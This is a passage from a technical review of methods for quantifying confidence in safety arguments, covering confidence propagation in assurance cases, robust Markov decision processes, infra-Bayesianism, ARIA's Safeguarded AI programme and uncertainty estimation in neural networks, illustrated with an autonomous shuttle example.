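| All needed, each building on the last | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | average | 0.85 |
| One removes every doubt that the others remove | highest confidence | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | 1 − product of doubts | 0.997 |

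(In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidences in the second and third subclaims if the earlier ones are true.) The same three numbers can therefore support almost any conclusion, so the choice of row needs at least as much justification as the numbers do.

The last row applies when different methods support the same claim. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. If the methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by the confidence in a sideclaim, here that the two methods are different enough. If confidence in the sideclaim is 90%, the result is about 89.6%.

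This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding a second line of support has reduced confidence. The calculation treats the claim as unsupported if the methods share blind spots, but the tests would still provide some evidence in that case. Using 95% for that case gives a total of 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

The average in the fourth row also needs careful interpretation. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and the confidence that the system can cope with each is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The weighted average, 90.5%, is a sensible estimate of the chance that the system will cope with whichever hazard arises next. The probability that it can cope with all of them is lower, at most 80%. Anyone writing a safety case should state which of these probabilities they are claiming.

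When a step depends on a sideclaim, multiplying the confidences gives much more plausible answers than the 2012 network did. If confidence that hazards A and B are gone is 90%, confidence in safety is 89.9% when the list of hazards is almost certainly complete, 76.5% when confidence in its completeness is the original 85%, and 0.09% when it is almost certainly incomplete.

The reply to the first counterexample depends on reviewers catching the weak claim. If they miss it, and it deserves only 60% confidence while the other 20 claims deserve 95% each, the average is still 93%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their main formulas are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. They suggest also checking the product or the sum of doubts, since a single weak claim sharply lowers the confidence calculated either way.

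### The test-oracle example

When subclaims have more complicated connections, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend drawing a Bayesian network for that part of the argument. Their example is software testing, where each test needs an oracle, a procedure that decides whether the program's output is right. Programmers write the program and testers derive the oracle from the same specification, so an error in the specification can produce both a faulty program and an oracle that approves it.

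In their network, the specification is correct with probability 99%. The program is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it is not. An oracle based on an incorrect specification is almost never right. The network gives an incorrect program a 33% chance of passing its tests. If assessors test only when they have high confidence that the specification is testable, that chance falls to 13%, and a correct program's chance of passing rises from 98.5% to 99.5%.

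However, the printed probabilities do not produce the 33% and 13%. An incorrect program is given a 5% chance of passing with a correct oracle and a 30% chance with a faulty one, so its overall chance of passing cannot exceed 30%. Recalculating with the printed numbers gives a fall from 13.7% to 7.6%. The 30% would have to be about 86% to give the published results.

The check on the specification helps in both versions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe their inputs as "plucked from the air". They value the network mainly because building it makes people think about how the subclaims are connected, and because it can show where more evidence would help most. The tests may add little to the final figure. In this example, the network's inputs imply a 98.5% chance that the program is correct before any testing, and passing the tests raises this to 99.5%.

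### Confidence in each step of reasoning

In 2026, Herd and colleagues returned to subjective logic with a rule for every part of an argument, so that software can calculate the opinion on the top claim from the evidence. Every step of reasoning needs two opinions about its conclusion, one assuming the premise is true and one assuming the premise is false. These opinions make explicit how good the reasoning is, which earlier methods often left out.

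They demonstrate this on a small argument about two hazards, where either of two protective measures is enough to control the second hazard. Each step has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if its premise is true, and complete disbelief if the premise is false.

| Evidence | Belief in the top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
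| Certain | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |

Even with perfect evidence, the belief is only 0.86, because each step reduces it. A simple chain of ten such steps would reduce complete belief to 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, the same as for the inspector's ten subclaims.

These settings would reveal a failed proof, because disbelief in the top claim would be complete if the evidence for the first hazard turned out to be false. This depends on the opinions chosen for each step, though, and an analyst who chose milder ones could get a result as insensitive as the 2012 network's. Herd and colleagues also say that their rules for combining evidence assume independence, which real arguments often violate, for instance when several measurements use the same data. They have not solved this problem, and larger arguments need many more opinions about individual steps.

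In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) label claims true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which requires consistent evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation, a trusted source and a sound method. Otherwise it is normally uncertain. If the justification for a step in the argument is uncertain or false, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the other evidence is.

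Their example is a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. In tests, it matches human experts looking at the same images. But nobody has ruled out that experts could find more cracks by inspecting the real structure, so the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection remains uncertain. With this approach, a weak claim stays visible even among 20 strong ones. However, any unresolved doubt has the same effect on the top claim, whether it is serious or slight, so the method cannot help an inspector decide which doubt to deal with first. Its inventors had not yet tested it on a real safety case.

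### Methods in words, and the cost of using them

Few people who write or review safety cases seem keen on numerical methods. Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber surveyed practitioners for a study published in 2025. In Diemert and Weber's summary, the extra effort was a key barrier to using any formal method of assessing confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report that participants also doubted whether a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" and whether the results were trustworthy.

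Bloomfield and Rushby use two historical examples to argue that numbers can sharpen judgment or suppress it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, military planners gave it a "fair chance" of success, a phrase that people understood differently. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates of risk that were far too low.

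Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, presents a compromise called Certus, which he developed with Weber. Reviewers describe their belief in words, usually on a nine-level scale from "reject" to "certain", and Certus represents each level as a fuzzy set. They then write rules for each step in the argument, such as giving a claim the lowest level among its subclaims, or roughly the average. Certus can also account for defeaters and indicators that change during operation.

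As before, an average can hide a weak claim. Using the lowest level avoids this but, like the max rule in possibility theory, does not account for how separate doubts add up. Diemert evaluated Certus through several analyses and a case study.

Diemert and Weber modelled an argument with about 350 nodes, 132 of them items of evidence, to compare the work involved in three methods. They counted the decisions each method would require, first with no shortcuts and then with default settings for four out of five reasoning steps.

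| Method | Decisions without defaults | Decisions with defaults | Estimated hours with defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network (Hobbs and Lloyd) | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer (Idmessaoud and colleagues) | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

The hours are calculated from the model, and nobody timed people using the methods. Diemert and Weber chose the model's times by intuition, allowing five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step of reasoning. They are also comparing their own method with its competitors, and Diemert works for a company that sells software for managing safety cases.

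Most of the gap between Dempster–Shafer and the other two methods comes from the model's assumption that each rating takes five minutes. Dempster–Shafer requires two ratings for each item of evidence, a decision and a confidence in it, and these take up 22 of the 26 hours. Someone who has just read a test report could probably give both ratings at once. If the pair took five minutes, the total would be about 15 hours, close to the other two.

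## Planning when the model is only known within bounds, 2005–2026

A safety case for the shuttle has to cover whole trips, in which each decision affects the next. Slowing down before one crossing changes how much time the shuttle has at the following one. The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has states (such as "approaching the crossing on a wet road"), actions possible in each state, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

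A policy is a rule for choosing actions. To find the best one, planners use an equation named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman. The value V(s) of a state s is the total reward we can expect from there on if we act as well as possible:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of P(s′ given s, a) × V(s′)]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because V appears on both sides, a program starts with a guess for every state, calculates the right-hand side, and repeats this with the new values. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

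The calculation requires exact transition probabilities, which engineers rarely have. Attempts to do without them go back to 1973, according to Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, but the standard version dates from 2005, when Garud Iyengar published it and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui did so independently. In a robust Markov decision process, each state and action comes with a set of possible distributions, and the equation uses the least favourable one:

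V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × min over P in the set for (s, a) of the sum over s′ of P(s′) × V(s′)]

This applies the worst-case rule for single decisions at every step. Researchers often describe it as a game against an opponent called "nature", who picks the probabilities.

The minimum expected value is easy to find when each probability has its own interval. Suppose that braking on a wet road leads to a collision (value 0) with probability 1–3%, a near miss (value 60) with probability 5–15%, and a clean stop (value 100) with probability 80–95%. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) give the method in a survey also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. It starts with the lower limits, which add up to 86%, and assigns the remaining 14% to the worst outcomes first. This raises the collision to 3% and the near miss to 15%, and the last 2% raises the clean stop to 82%. The minimum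 expected value is then 0.15 × 60 + 0.82 × 100 = 91.

### A ten-step trip

Suppose a trip has ten steps, each with a chance of failure between 1% and 3%. If the only reward is 1 for finishing and γ is 1, the value of a state is the probability of finishing from there. Calculated backwards from the end, this value is 1 after the last step, at least 0.97 before the last step, at least 0.97² one step earlier, and so on. The probability of completing all ten steps is therefore at least 0.97¹⁰, or 73.7%. With the most favourable probabilities it is at most 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the trip fails with a probability between 9.6% and 26.3%.

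Now let the shuttle choose between this route and a longer one that engineers know better.

| Route | Steps | Failure chance per step | Failure chance for the trip | Using the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 1–3% | 9.6–26.3% | 18.3% |
| Detour | 12 | 1.5–2% | 16.6–21.5% | 19.1% |

A planner that uses the midpoints takes the direct route, and a robust planner takes the detour. The detour raises the chance of failure by at least seven percentage points if the true rate on the direct route is 1%, but lowers it by almost five points or more if that rate is 3%.

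### Why the sets must be independent

The robust equation uses the worst probabilities for each state separately. This gives the right answer only if the probabilities in one state don't constrain those in another. Suppose evening traffic divides between a main street and a back road, and the main street's share, p, is between 20% and 80%. The shuttle crosses both, and at each crossing it loses a minute with a probability equal to that road's share of the traffic. Its expected delay is p + (1 − p) = 1 minute, whatever p is. But the robust equation uses 80% for both roads and gives 1.6 minutes.

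Researchers call the independence assumption rectangularity, because a rectangle contains every combination of the x and y values in its ranges. Grand-Clément shows that if the set is not rectangular, even after any gaps are filled in to make it convex, then for some rewards no single policy is best from every starting point. Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. A method that always did this quickly could also quickly determine whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, and nobody knows a fast general method for that problem.

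A robust policy may also need memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can toss a coin the first time, see what happens, and choose correctly from then on. With a policy that depends only on the current state, it has to keep tossing the coin. But if we allow every probability between 0 and 1, the worst case is that both actions succeed half the time, and remembering the first result doesn't help.

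For convex, rectangular sets, at least one best policy always exists that does not depend on the past. Such a policy is much easier to compute and inspect, but a shuttle following it learns nothing from a trip unless engineers use the new data to narrow the sets and recalculate the policy.

### Learning the bounds and checking the plan

The sets can come from test data. Whenever a set contains the true probabilities, the robust policy does at least as well as its calculated worst case, because that worst case is taken over every member of the set. So if a procedure produces sets that contain the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, the calculated worst case is a valid lower bound on the policy's performance at least 95% of the time. The 95% has the same meaning as in the rule of three.

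When several probabilities are unknown, engineers must divide the permitted error among them. For ten steps with separate failure rates, they can allow each interval a 0.5% chance of missing the true rate, so that the chance of any miss is at most 5%. If 2% of the trials of a step fail, exact binomial limits place its failure rate between 1% and 3% after about 2,200 trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that takes no account of how rare failures are, would need about 30,000 trials for limits equally close to 2%, which may make a test programme too expensive.

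A program called a probabilistic model checker can then compare the model with a requirement by calculating, for example, the probability of ever reaching a state labelled "collision". Suilen and colleagues name two, PRISM and Storm, that include methods for robust models. For the direct route, every probability in the set meets a requirement that no more than 30% of trips fail, and none meets a limit of 5%. Only some meet a limit of 20%, so the engineers need more data or a different plan to decide whether that requirement holds.

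In *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) had a simulated underwater robot do such checks during its mission. The robot inspected six chains that anchor floating wind turbines and could clean them with a water jet. It was to clean as many chains as possible while keeping the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5% and its expected energy use within the remaining charge. Before each cleaning attempt, it updated its ranges and checked every plan that included cleaning the current chain.

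At the third chain, the robot had eight such plans, all of which met both limits, so it chose to clean all the remaining chains. The first attempt failed and used up energy, leaving seven acceptable plans. The second also failed, leaving five, and the third succeeded. A planner with fixed estimates would have missed part of the drop in acceptable plans, because each failure also lowered the estimated reliability of cleaning.

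The ranges in this study have no stated error probability. For rare events such as damage, the robot's estimates started from a few partial prior beliefs about the rate, much as in conservative Bayesian inference. For common events such as failed cleaning attempts, they started from a set of priors, as Walley's did. The 5% limit therefore holds only if those prior beliefs are sound and the inspection and travel rates, which the team treated as known, are correct. The number of possible plans doubles with each added chain, from 32 for the last five chains to 64 for all six.

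### The price of caution

A narrow range of failure probabilities for each step can become a wide range over a long trip. Over 50 steps, a failure chance of 1–3% per step becomes 39–78% for the trip. Even over ten steps, a range of 0.5–5% per step becomes 5–40%. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, report that rectangular models have a reputation for being too conservative. One reason, shown by the traffic example, is that the worst case may combine probabilities that cannot occur together.

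More data can narrow the ranges, but planners can also rule out impossible combinations. Suppose there are roadworks on exactly one of two routes. They are on route A with probability x, which is between 10% and 90%, and otherwise on route B. A clear route is worth 100 and a blocked one 50. If we judge each route by its own worst case, both are worth 55. But a shuttle that chooses by coin toss has an expected value of 75 whatever x is, because exactly one route is clear. An example in Suilen and colleagues has the same two values. The planner gets 75 only if the set of models links the two actions. The robust equation can still handle this link because both actions belong to the same state. The best policy may then be random, which is as hard to justify here as for a single decision.

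Another remedy, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many steps can have the higher failure rate. If at most three of the ten steps can have a failure rate of 3% and the others have 1%, the worst case for the trip falls from 26.3% to 14.9%. The engineers then need evidence that the limit is three, which may be harder to get than evidence about a single step. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies sets that link probabilities across only some of the states, which makes the models less simple but the answers less pessimistic. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the general pattern that weaker independence assumptions make the calculated values less conservative and the problems harder to solve.

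### Infra-Bayesianism

All these methods assume that the engineers have listed the right states. Real environments include people and other machines, and may be more complicated than anything the agent could compute. This is also a problem for Bayesian learning, because its usual guarantees require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this case. An ordinary hypothesis gives, for each policy, one probability distribution over everything that could happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a law, can instead give a credal set of such distributions, so it can describe one regularity and leave everything else open. For example, a law might require route A to be clear with a probability of at least 70% each day, whatever happened before, and place no constraint on route B. The true environment satisfies the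 law if its distribution belongs to the set, even when no hypothesis describes that environment exactly.

The agent judges a policy by its highest expected loss over the set. Its regret under a law is how much worse this is than the best achievable figure:

regret = worst expected loss of the agent's policy − lowest worst expected loss of any policy

If the law is true, the actual expected loss cannot exceed the worst one in the set. So

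actual expected loss ≤ lowest worst expected loss of any policy + regret

A set of laws is learnable if some method makes the regret shrink towards zero under every law in the set as γ approaches 1 and the distant future counts for more. If each delay counts as a loss of 1, always taking route A has a worst-case expected loss of 0.3 per day. In the long run, an agent that learns the law will expect delays on at most about 30% of days, however complicated the traffic is.

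The guarantee can fall far short of the best possible result. If route B is clear on exactly the days when route A is blocked, someone who knew the pattern would never be late, but the agent may be late on 30% of days and still have no regret under the law. The theory does not compare the agent with the best policy for the real environment, although some readers expected it to. That guarantee would be stronger, but no agent can meet it when the environment is too complicated to learn. At the other extreme, the law "anything can happen" is always true but provides no guarantee.

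In the basic theory, the agent gives each law a prior probability and uses the worst case within each law. Critics also asked what could justify exact probabilities for laws when laws were introduced because the truth lies outside the hypotheses. Defenders reply that the list will probably include an informative law that describes the truth roughly but correctly, and that the prior only determines which laws the agent should learn fastest. They add that the theory also works with a set of priors, or with none.

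The prior still matters in practice. Regret is never negative, so the regret under a law is at most the average regret divided by that law's prior probability. With an average regret of 0.001, a law with a prior of 10% has a regret of at most 0.01. If its prior is one in 1,000, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out when losses range from 0 to 1. Infra-Bayesianism therefore needs only a useful partial hypothesis with a reasonable prior, rather than a complete true one. This requirement is easier to meet, but the theorems cannot show that a given shuttle has such a law on its list.

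The agent chooses a complete policy in advance, which avoids the problem with dilation. But this takes more computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its world model

In May 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying mathematical proof to advanced AI systems. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, uses a world model to describe how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification to state which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to prove that the system meets the specification in that model.

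The proof applies only to the model. If the model sets the failure rate at exactly 2% per step, a verifier could prove that the ten-step trip fails 18.3% of the time. The proof would be valid, but the true figure might still be 26% if the real rate is higher. If the model includes the range from 1% to 3%, the verifier can prove only that the trip fails at most 26.3% of the time, but that limit holds for every rate in the range. The world model therefore has to include the uncertainty in its probabilities.

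Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for open surroundings like a town. Engineers can put bounds only on things they have thought of, and a proof would not show that they had left out wheelchair users. Supporters can answer that the model doesn't have to predict what people will do, as long as its sets include whatever they do. But if the sets allow a pedestrian to step out at any moment, the verifier may be unable to prove any policy safe except staying parked. The proposal needs bounds that are both true and narrow, and nobody has shown how to get such bounds for human behaviour.

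The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple started it to show that advanced AI could control physical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme has since moved away from both aims.

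Dalrymple cancelled the part of the programme that was to train specialised AI systems. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, who took over as director in 2026, describes the change in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

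ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and will concentrate on cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove widely used software and hardware secure, including code on millions of Android devices.

Software is a more promising place to start because a programming language, unlike a street, has exact rules, which makes its world model much easier to write. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which proved software components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence for proofs about software, but it does little to answer the doubts about modelling pedestrians.

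Ammann wants a common modelling language that can express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which Frank Knight considered unmeasurable. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. She also proposes monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model. For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, she suggests that the goal may have to be consistency instead of correctness.

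ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Kosoy's work on learning theory as closed. Two projects on verification are still active, one led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford and the other by Radu Calinescu at York, who was on the team behind the underwater robot. The physical projects from the first round continue to their planned end. Researchers on one of them have interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has not yet decided whether to hold another call for applications before then.

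## Uncertainty estimates from neural networks, 2015–2026

A planner on the shuttle needs to know how likely it is that a person is ahead, and it gets that number from a neural network. For each camera image, the network calculates a raw score, or logit, for every possible label. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

output for label k = exp(logit of k) / sum over all labels j of exp(logit of j)

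With logits of 2 for "person" and 0 for "no person", the softmax function gives an output of 0.88 for "person". Softmax outputs look like probabilities, but the formula does not ensure that they match how often the network is right.

The probabilities that neural networks output for their predicted labels are often too high because of how engineers train the networks. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the output for the correct label. Like the Brier score, this is a strictly proper scoring rule, so with unlimited fresh data it would favour the true probabilities. But a large network can learn to classify nearly all its training images correctly, and training can then lower the loss further by making the logits bigger. For example, doubling the logits can raise the output from 0.88 to 0.98 and cut the loss from 0.13 to 0.02 without changing the predicted label.

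*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) tested networks on a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. A five-layer network was nearly calibrated, but a 110-layer network was much more confident than it was accurate. Late in training, one network's error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on them got worse.

Softmax also compares labels only with one another. When an image is unlike anything in the training data, the outputs must still add up to 1, and one label may get most of the total. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) report in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that a standard network, given deliberately difficult photographs, labelled a pelican as a jeweller's loupe with 87% confidence and a pug as a swing with 95%.

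### Measuring and correcting calibration

To check a network's calibration, engineers sort its predictions into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

error = sum over bands of (share of predictions in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose the shuttle's detector has an average confidence of 95% on 600 images and is right on 90% of them. On another 400 images, its average confidence is 70% and it is right on 73%. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 percentage points.

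A detector can have a low calibration error without being useful. If 2% of scenes contain a person, a detector that gives "person" a probability of 2% in every scene is perfectly calibrated but never detects anyone. Errors within a confidence band can also cancel out. If a detector is always 90% confident but is right 99% of the time by day and 81% at night, its calibration error is zero when half the images come from each. An inspector should therefore ask for separate results for night scenes.

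Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction called temperature scaling works well. It divides all the logits by one number, T, before softmax. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images kept out of training. With T = 2, the output of 0.88 becomes 0.73. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

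The correction assumes that later images resemble the ones used to choose T. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as conditions moved away from the training conditions. A temperature chosen using images from dry nights may therefore leave the detector overconfident in the rain.

### Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

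A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. (It is not the kind of Bayesian network that Pearl developed.) Engineers choose a prior distribution, update it on the training data with Bayes' rule, and average the network's predictions over the resulting posterior distribution. The exact calculation is impossible with millions of weights, so they approximate it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that the result depends on the quality of the approximation and on whether the prior is reasonable, and that priors chosen for convenience can give unreasonable answers.

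In 2015 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed a shortcut for estimating a network's uncertainty using dropout, a training technique that many networks already used. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally stop using it after training. Gal and Ghahramani kept it on and ran each input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

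Gal and Ghahramani interpreted dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted this interpretation because engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance, while a posterior distribution has to depend on the data. With a fixed rate, the method switches off the same share of units whether the network was trained on 1,000 images or a million.

A deep ensemble is easy to build. Engineers train several networks, typically five, on the same data, but each network starts from different random weights and processes the data in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities. Training each network on its own random resample of the data worked less well, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

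Training pushes all five networks towards the same answers on familiar images, but their answers can differ on unfamiliar ones. In tests, ensembles matched or beat dropout sampling and gave less confident predictions for kinds of image missing from training. However, running five networks on every image takes more computation, and the shuttle has to decide many times a second.

### Splitting the uncertainty

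An ensemble's average hides whether its members agree. Researchers usually recover this information with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability p it is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when the outcome is certain. The total uncertainty of an ensemble splits into two parts:

total = H(average of the members' probabilities)

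aleatoric = average of the members' values of H

epistemic = total − aleatoric

| Two members' probabilities of a person | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.05 and 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The average is 0.5 in both of the top two rows, but only the members with 0.9 and 0.1 disagree. In the bottom row, the epistemic uncertainty is only 0.02 bits. Yet if the shuttle should brake whenever the probability of a person exceeds 1%, one member's probability is above that threshold and the other's is below it. An alarm set at, say, 0.3 bits would miss this disagreement.

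### Evidential networks

Researchers have also tried to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single network. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced softmax with a layer that outputs an amount of evidence for each label, which can be zero or any positive number. With K labels and evidence e₁ to e_K, these outputs define a Dirichlet distribution and an opinion in subjective logic:

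S = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K + K

belief in label k = e_k / S, uncertainty = K / S, probability of label k = (e_k + 1) / S

If the evidence is 9 for "person" and 1 for "no person", then S is 12 and the opinion is the same as for nine successes in ten trials. The evidence from the trials is a count, but an evidential network calculates the 9 and the 1 from a single image, so it has to learn in training how much evidence to output.

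For each label, Sensoy and colleagues used the loss

(y − p)² + p × (1 − p) / (S + 1)

where p is the label's probability and y is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is not. The second term is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. An extra penalty pushes evidence for wrong labels towards zero. In one demonstration they gradually rotated a handwritten 1. A standard network classified it as a 2 with high confidence when it had turned by 60 to 100 degrees, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

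Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that losses of this kind do not teach a network how much it knows. Suppose 90% of the images of a certain type contain a person, and the network correctly gives them p = 0.9. Its average loss for "person" is then

0.09 + 0.09 / (S + 1)

The loss is 0.097 if S is 12 and 0.0901 if S is 1,000. Without the penalty, more evidence always lowers the loss, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs complete certainty, whether it has seen ten such images or a million.

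A penalty can stop the evidence growing, but its strength then determines the uncertainty estimate. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a widely used group of losses that pull the whole distribution towards a uniform one. If the penalty has weight λ, the total evidence after ideal training is 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and two labels, the uncertainty is always 2/12, however large the training set was.

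Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the data. Labels give the correct answer, but no dataset records how uncertain a learner should be because of its limited knowledge. The right level of uncertainty depends partly on the learner's assumptions, since a more flexible model is less certain after training on the same images.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proposed judging a network's uncertainty estimates against how much its probability for a given image would vary if it were retrained on many fresh datasets of the same size. They found that evidential networks do not reproduce this variation. A higher uncertainty estimate from such a network may show that one image is more unusual than another, but its numerical value has no fixed meaning.

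A relative measure of uncertainty is enough to pick out unfamiliar images, and Shen and colleagues think evidential networks work mainly as detectors of such images. As a remedy, they train several networks on resampled data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. This requires some of the extra training that the evidential method was supposed to avoid.

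Some users of evidential learning accept the criticism but keep the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from clicks, treats it as a useful heuristic. Training is stopped early, and the model is rewarded for spreading its confidence over several explanations. That may be good enough for search results, but a safety case that includes a numerical uncertainty estimate would need evidence of what the number means.

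### Is the split well defined?

Ensembles do not learn their spread from a loss, but critics also question the split of entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Jürgens and colleagues note that Wimmer and others asked in 2023 whether total uncertainty is the sum of the two. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, object that a quantity defined as the remainder of a subtraction has no clear meaning of its own. They instead measure epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the two most different distributions in a credal set. They give aleatoric uncertainty as a range, because the distributions may differ in how much randomness they imply.

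*Position* (2025) goes further and calls current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete". Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, explains the argument. A model's predictions can differ from the truth because trained models vary and because they share a bias. Disagreement within an ensemble reveals only the variation. If the training images contain no wheelchair users, all five networks might give a wheelchair user a 90% probability of being a bin, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty would be zero.

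Hoarau replies that engineers can still use the data they have to check whether a reported spread is trustworthy. For example, they can collect all the scenes for which two networks give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that a person is present. The variance of these two probabilities is 0.16. If half of the scenes contain a person, the average squared distance between the networks' probabilities and the true rate is also 0.16, so the spread is right. If 80% of them do, the average squared distance is 0.25, so the reported uncertainty is too low.

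Hoarau calls a model that passes this test for every pattern of predictions epistemically calibrated. He proves that in such a model, the spread of the predictions adds no information about the answer beyond their average. For example, scenes with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 contain a person exactly as often as scenes where both predictions are 0.5. This supports the Bayesian view that a single probability is enough for a decision that cannot wait. The spread can still help engineers decide where to collect more data. But the test cannot detect a bias about wheelchair users if no wheelchair users appear in the test scenes.

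### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It turns the outputs of any network into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, whether or not those outputs are calibrated. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, the Shafer of Dempster–Shafer theory, presented it in a 2005 book. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training.
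2. Give each of them a score of 1 minus the network's output for the correct label.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses. Call this score q.
4. For a new image, list every label whose score would be at most q.

With 999 images and α = 5%, q is the 950th score. Suppose it is 0.93. The set then contains every label with an output of at least 0.07. If the outputs are 0.90 for a person, 0.06 for a dog and 0.04 for a bin, the set is just "person". If they are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, it contains all three. The guarantee is

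P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

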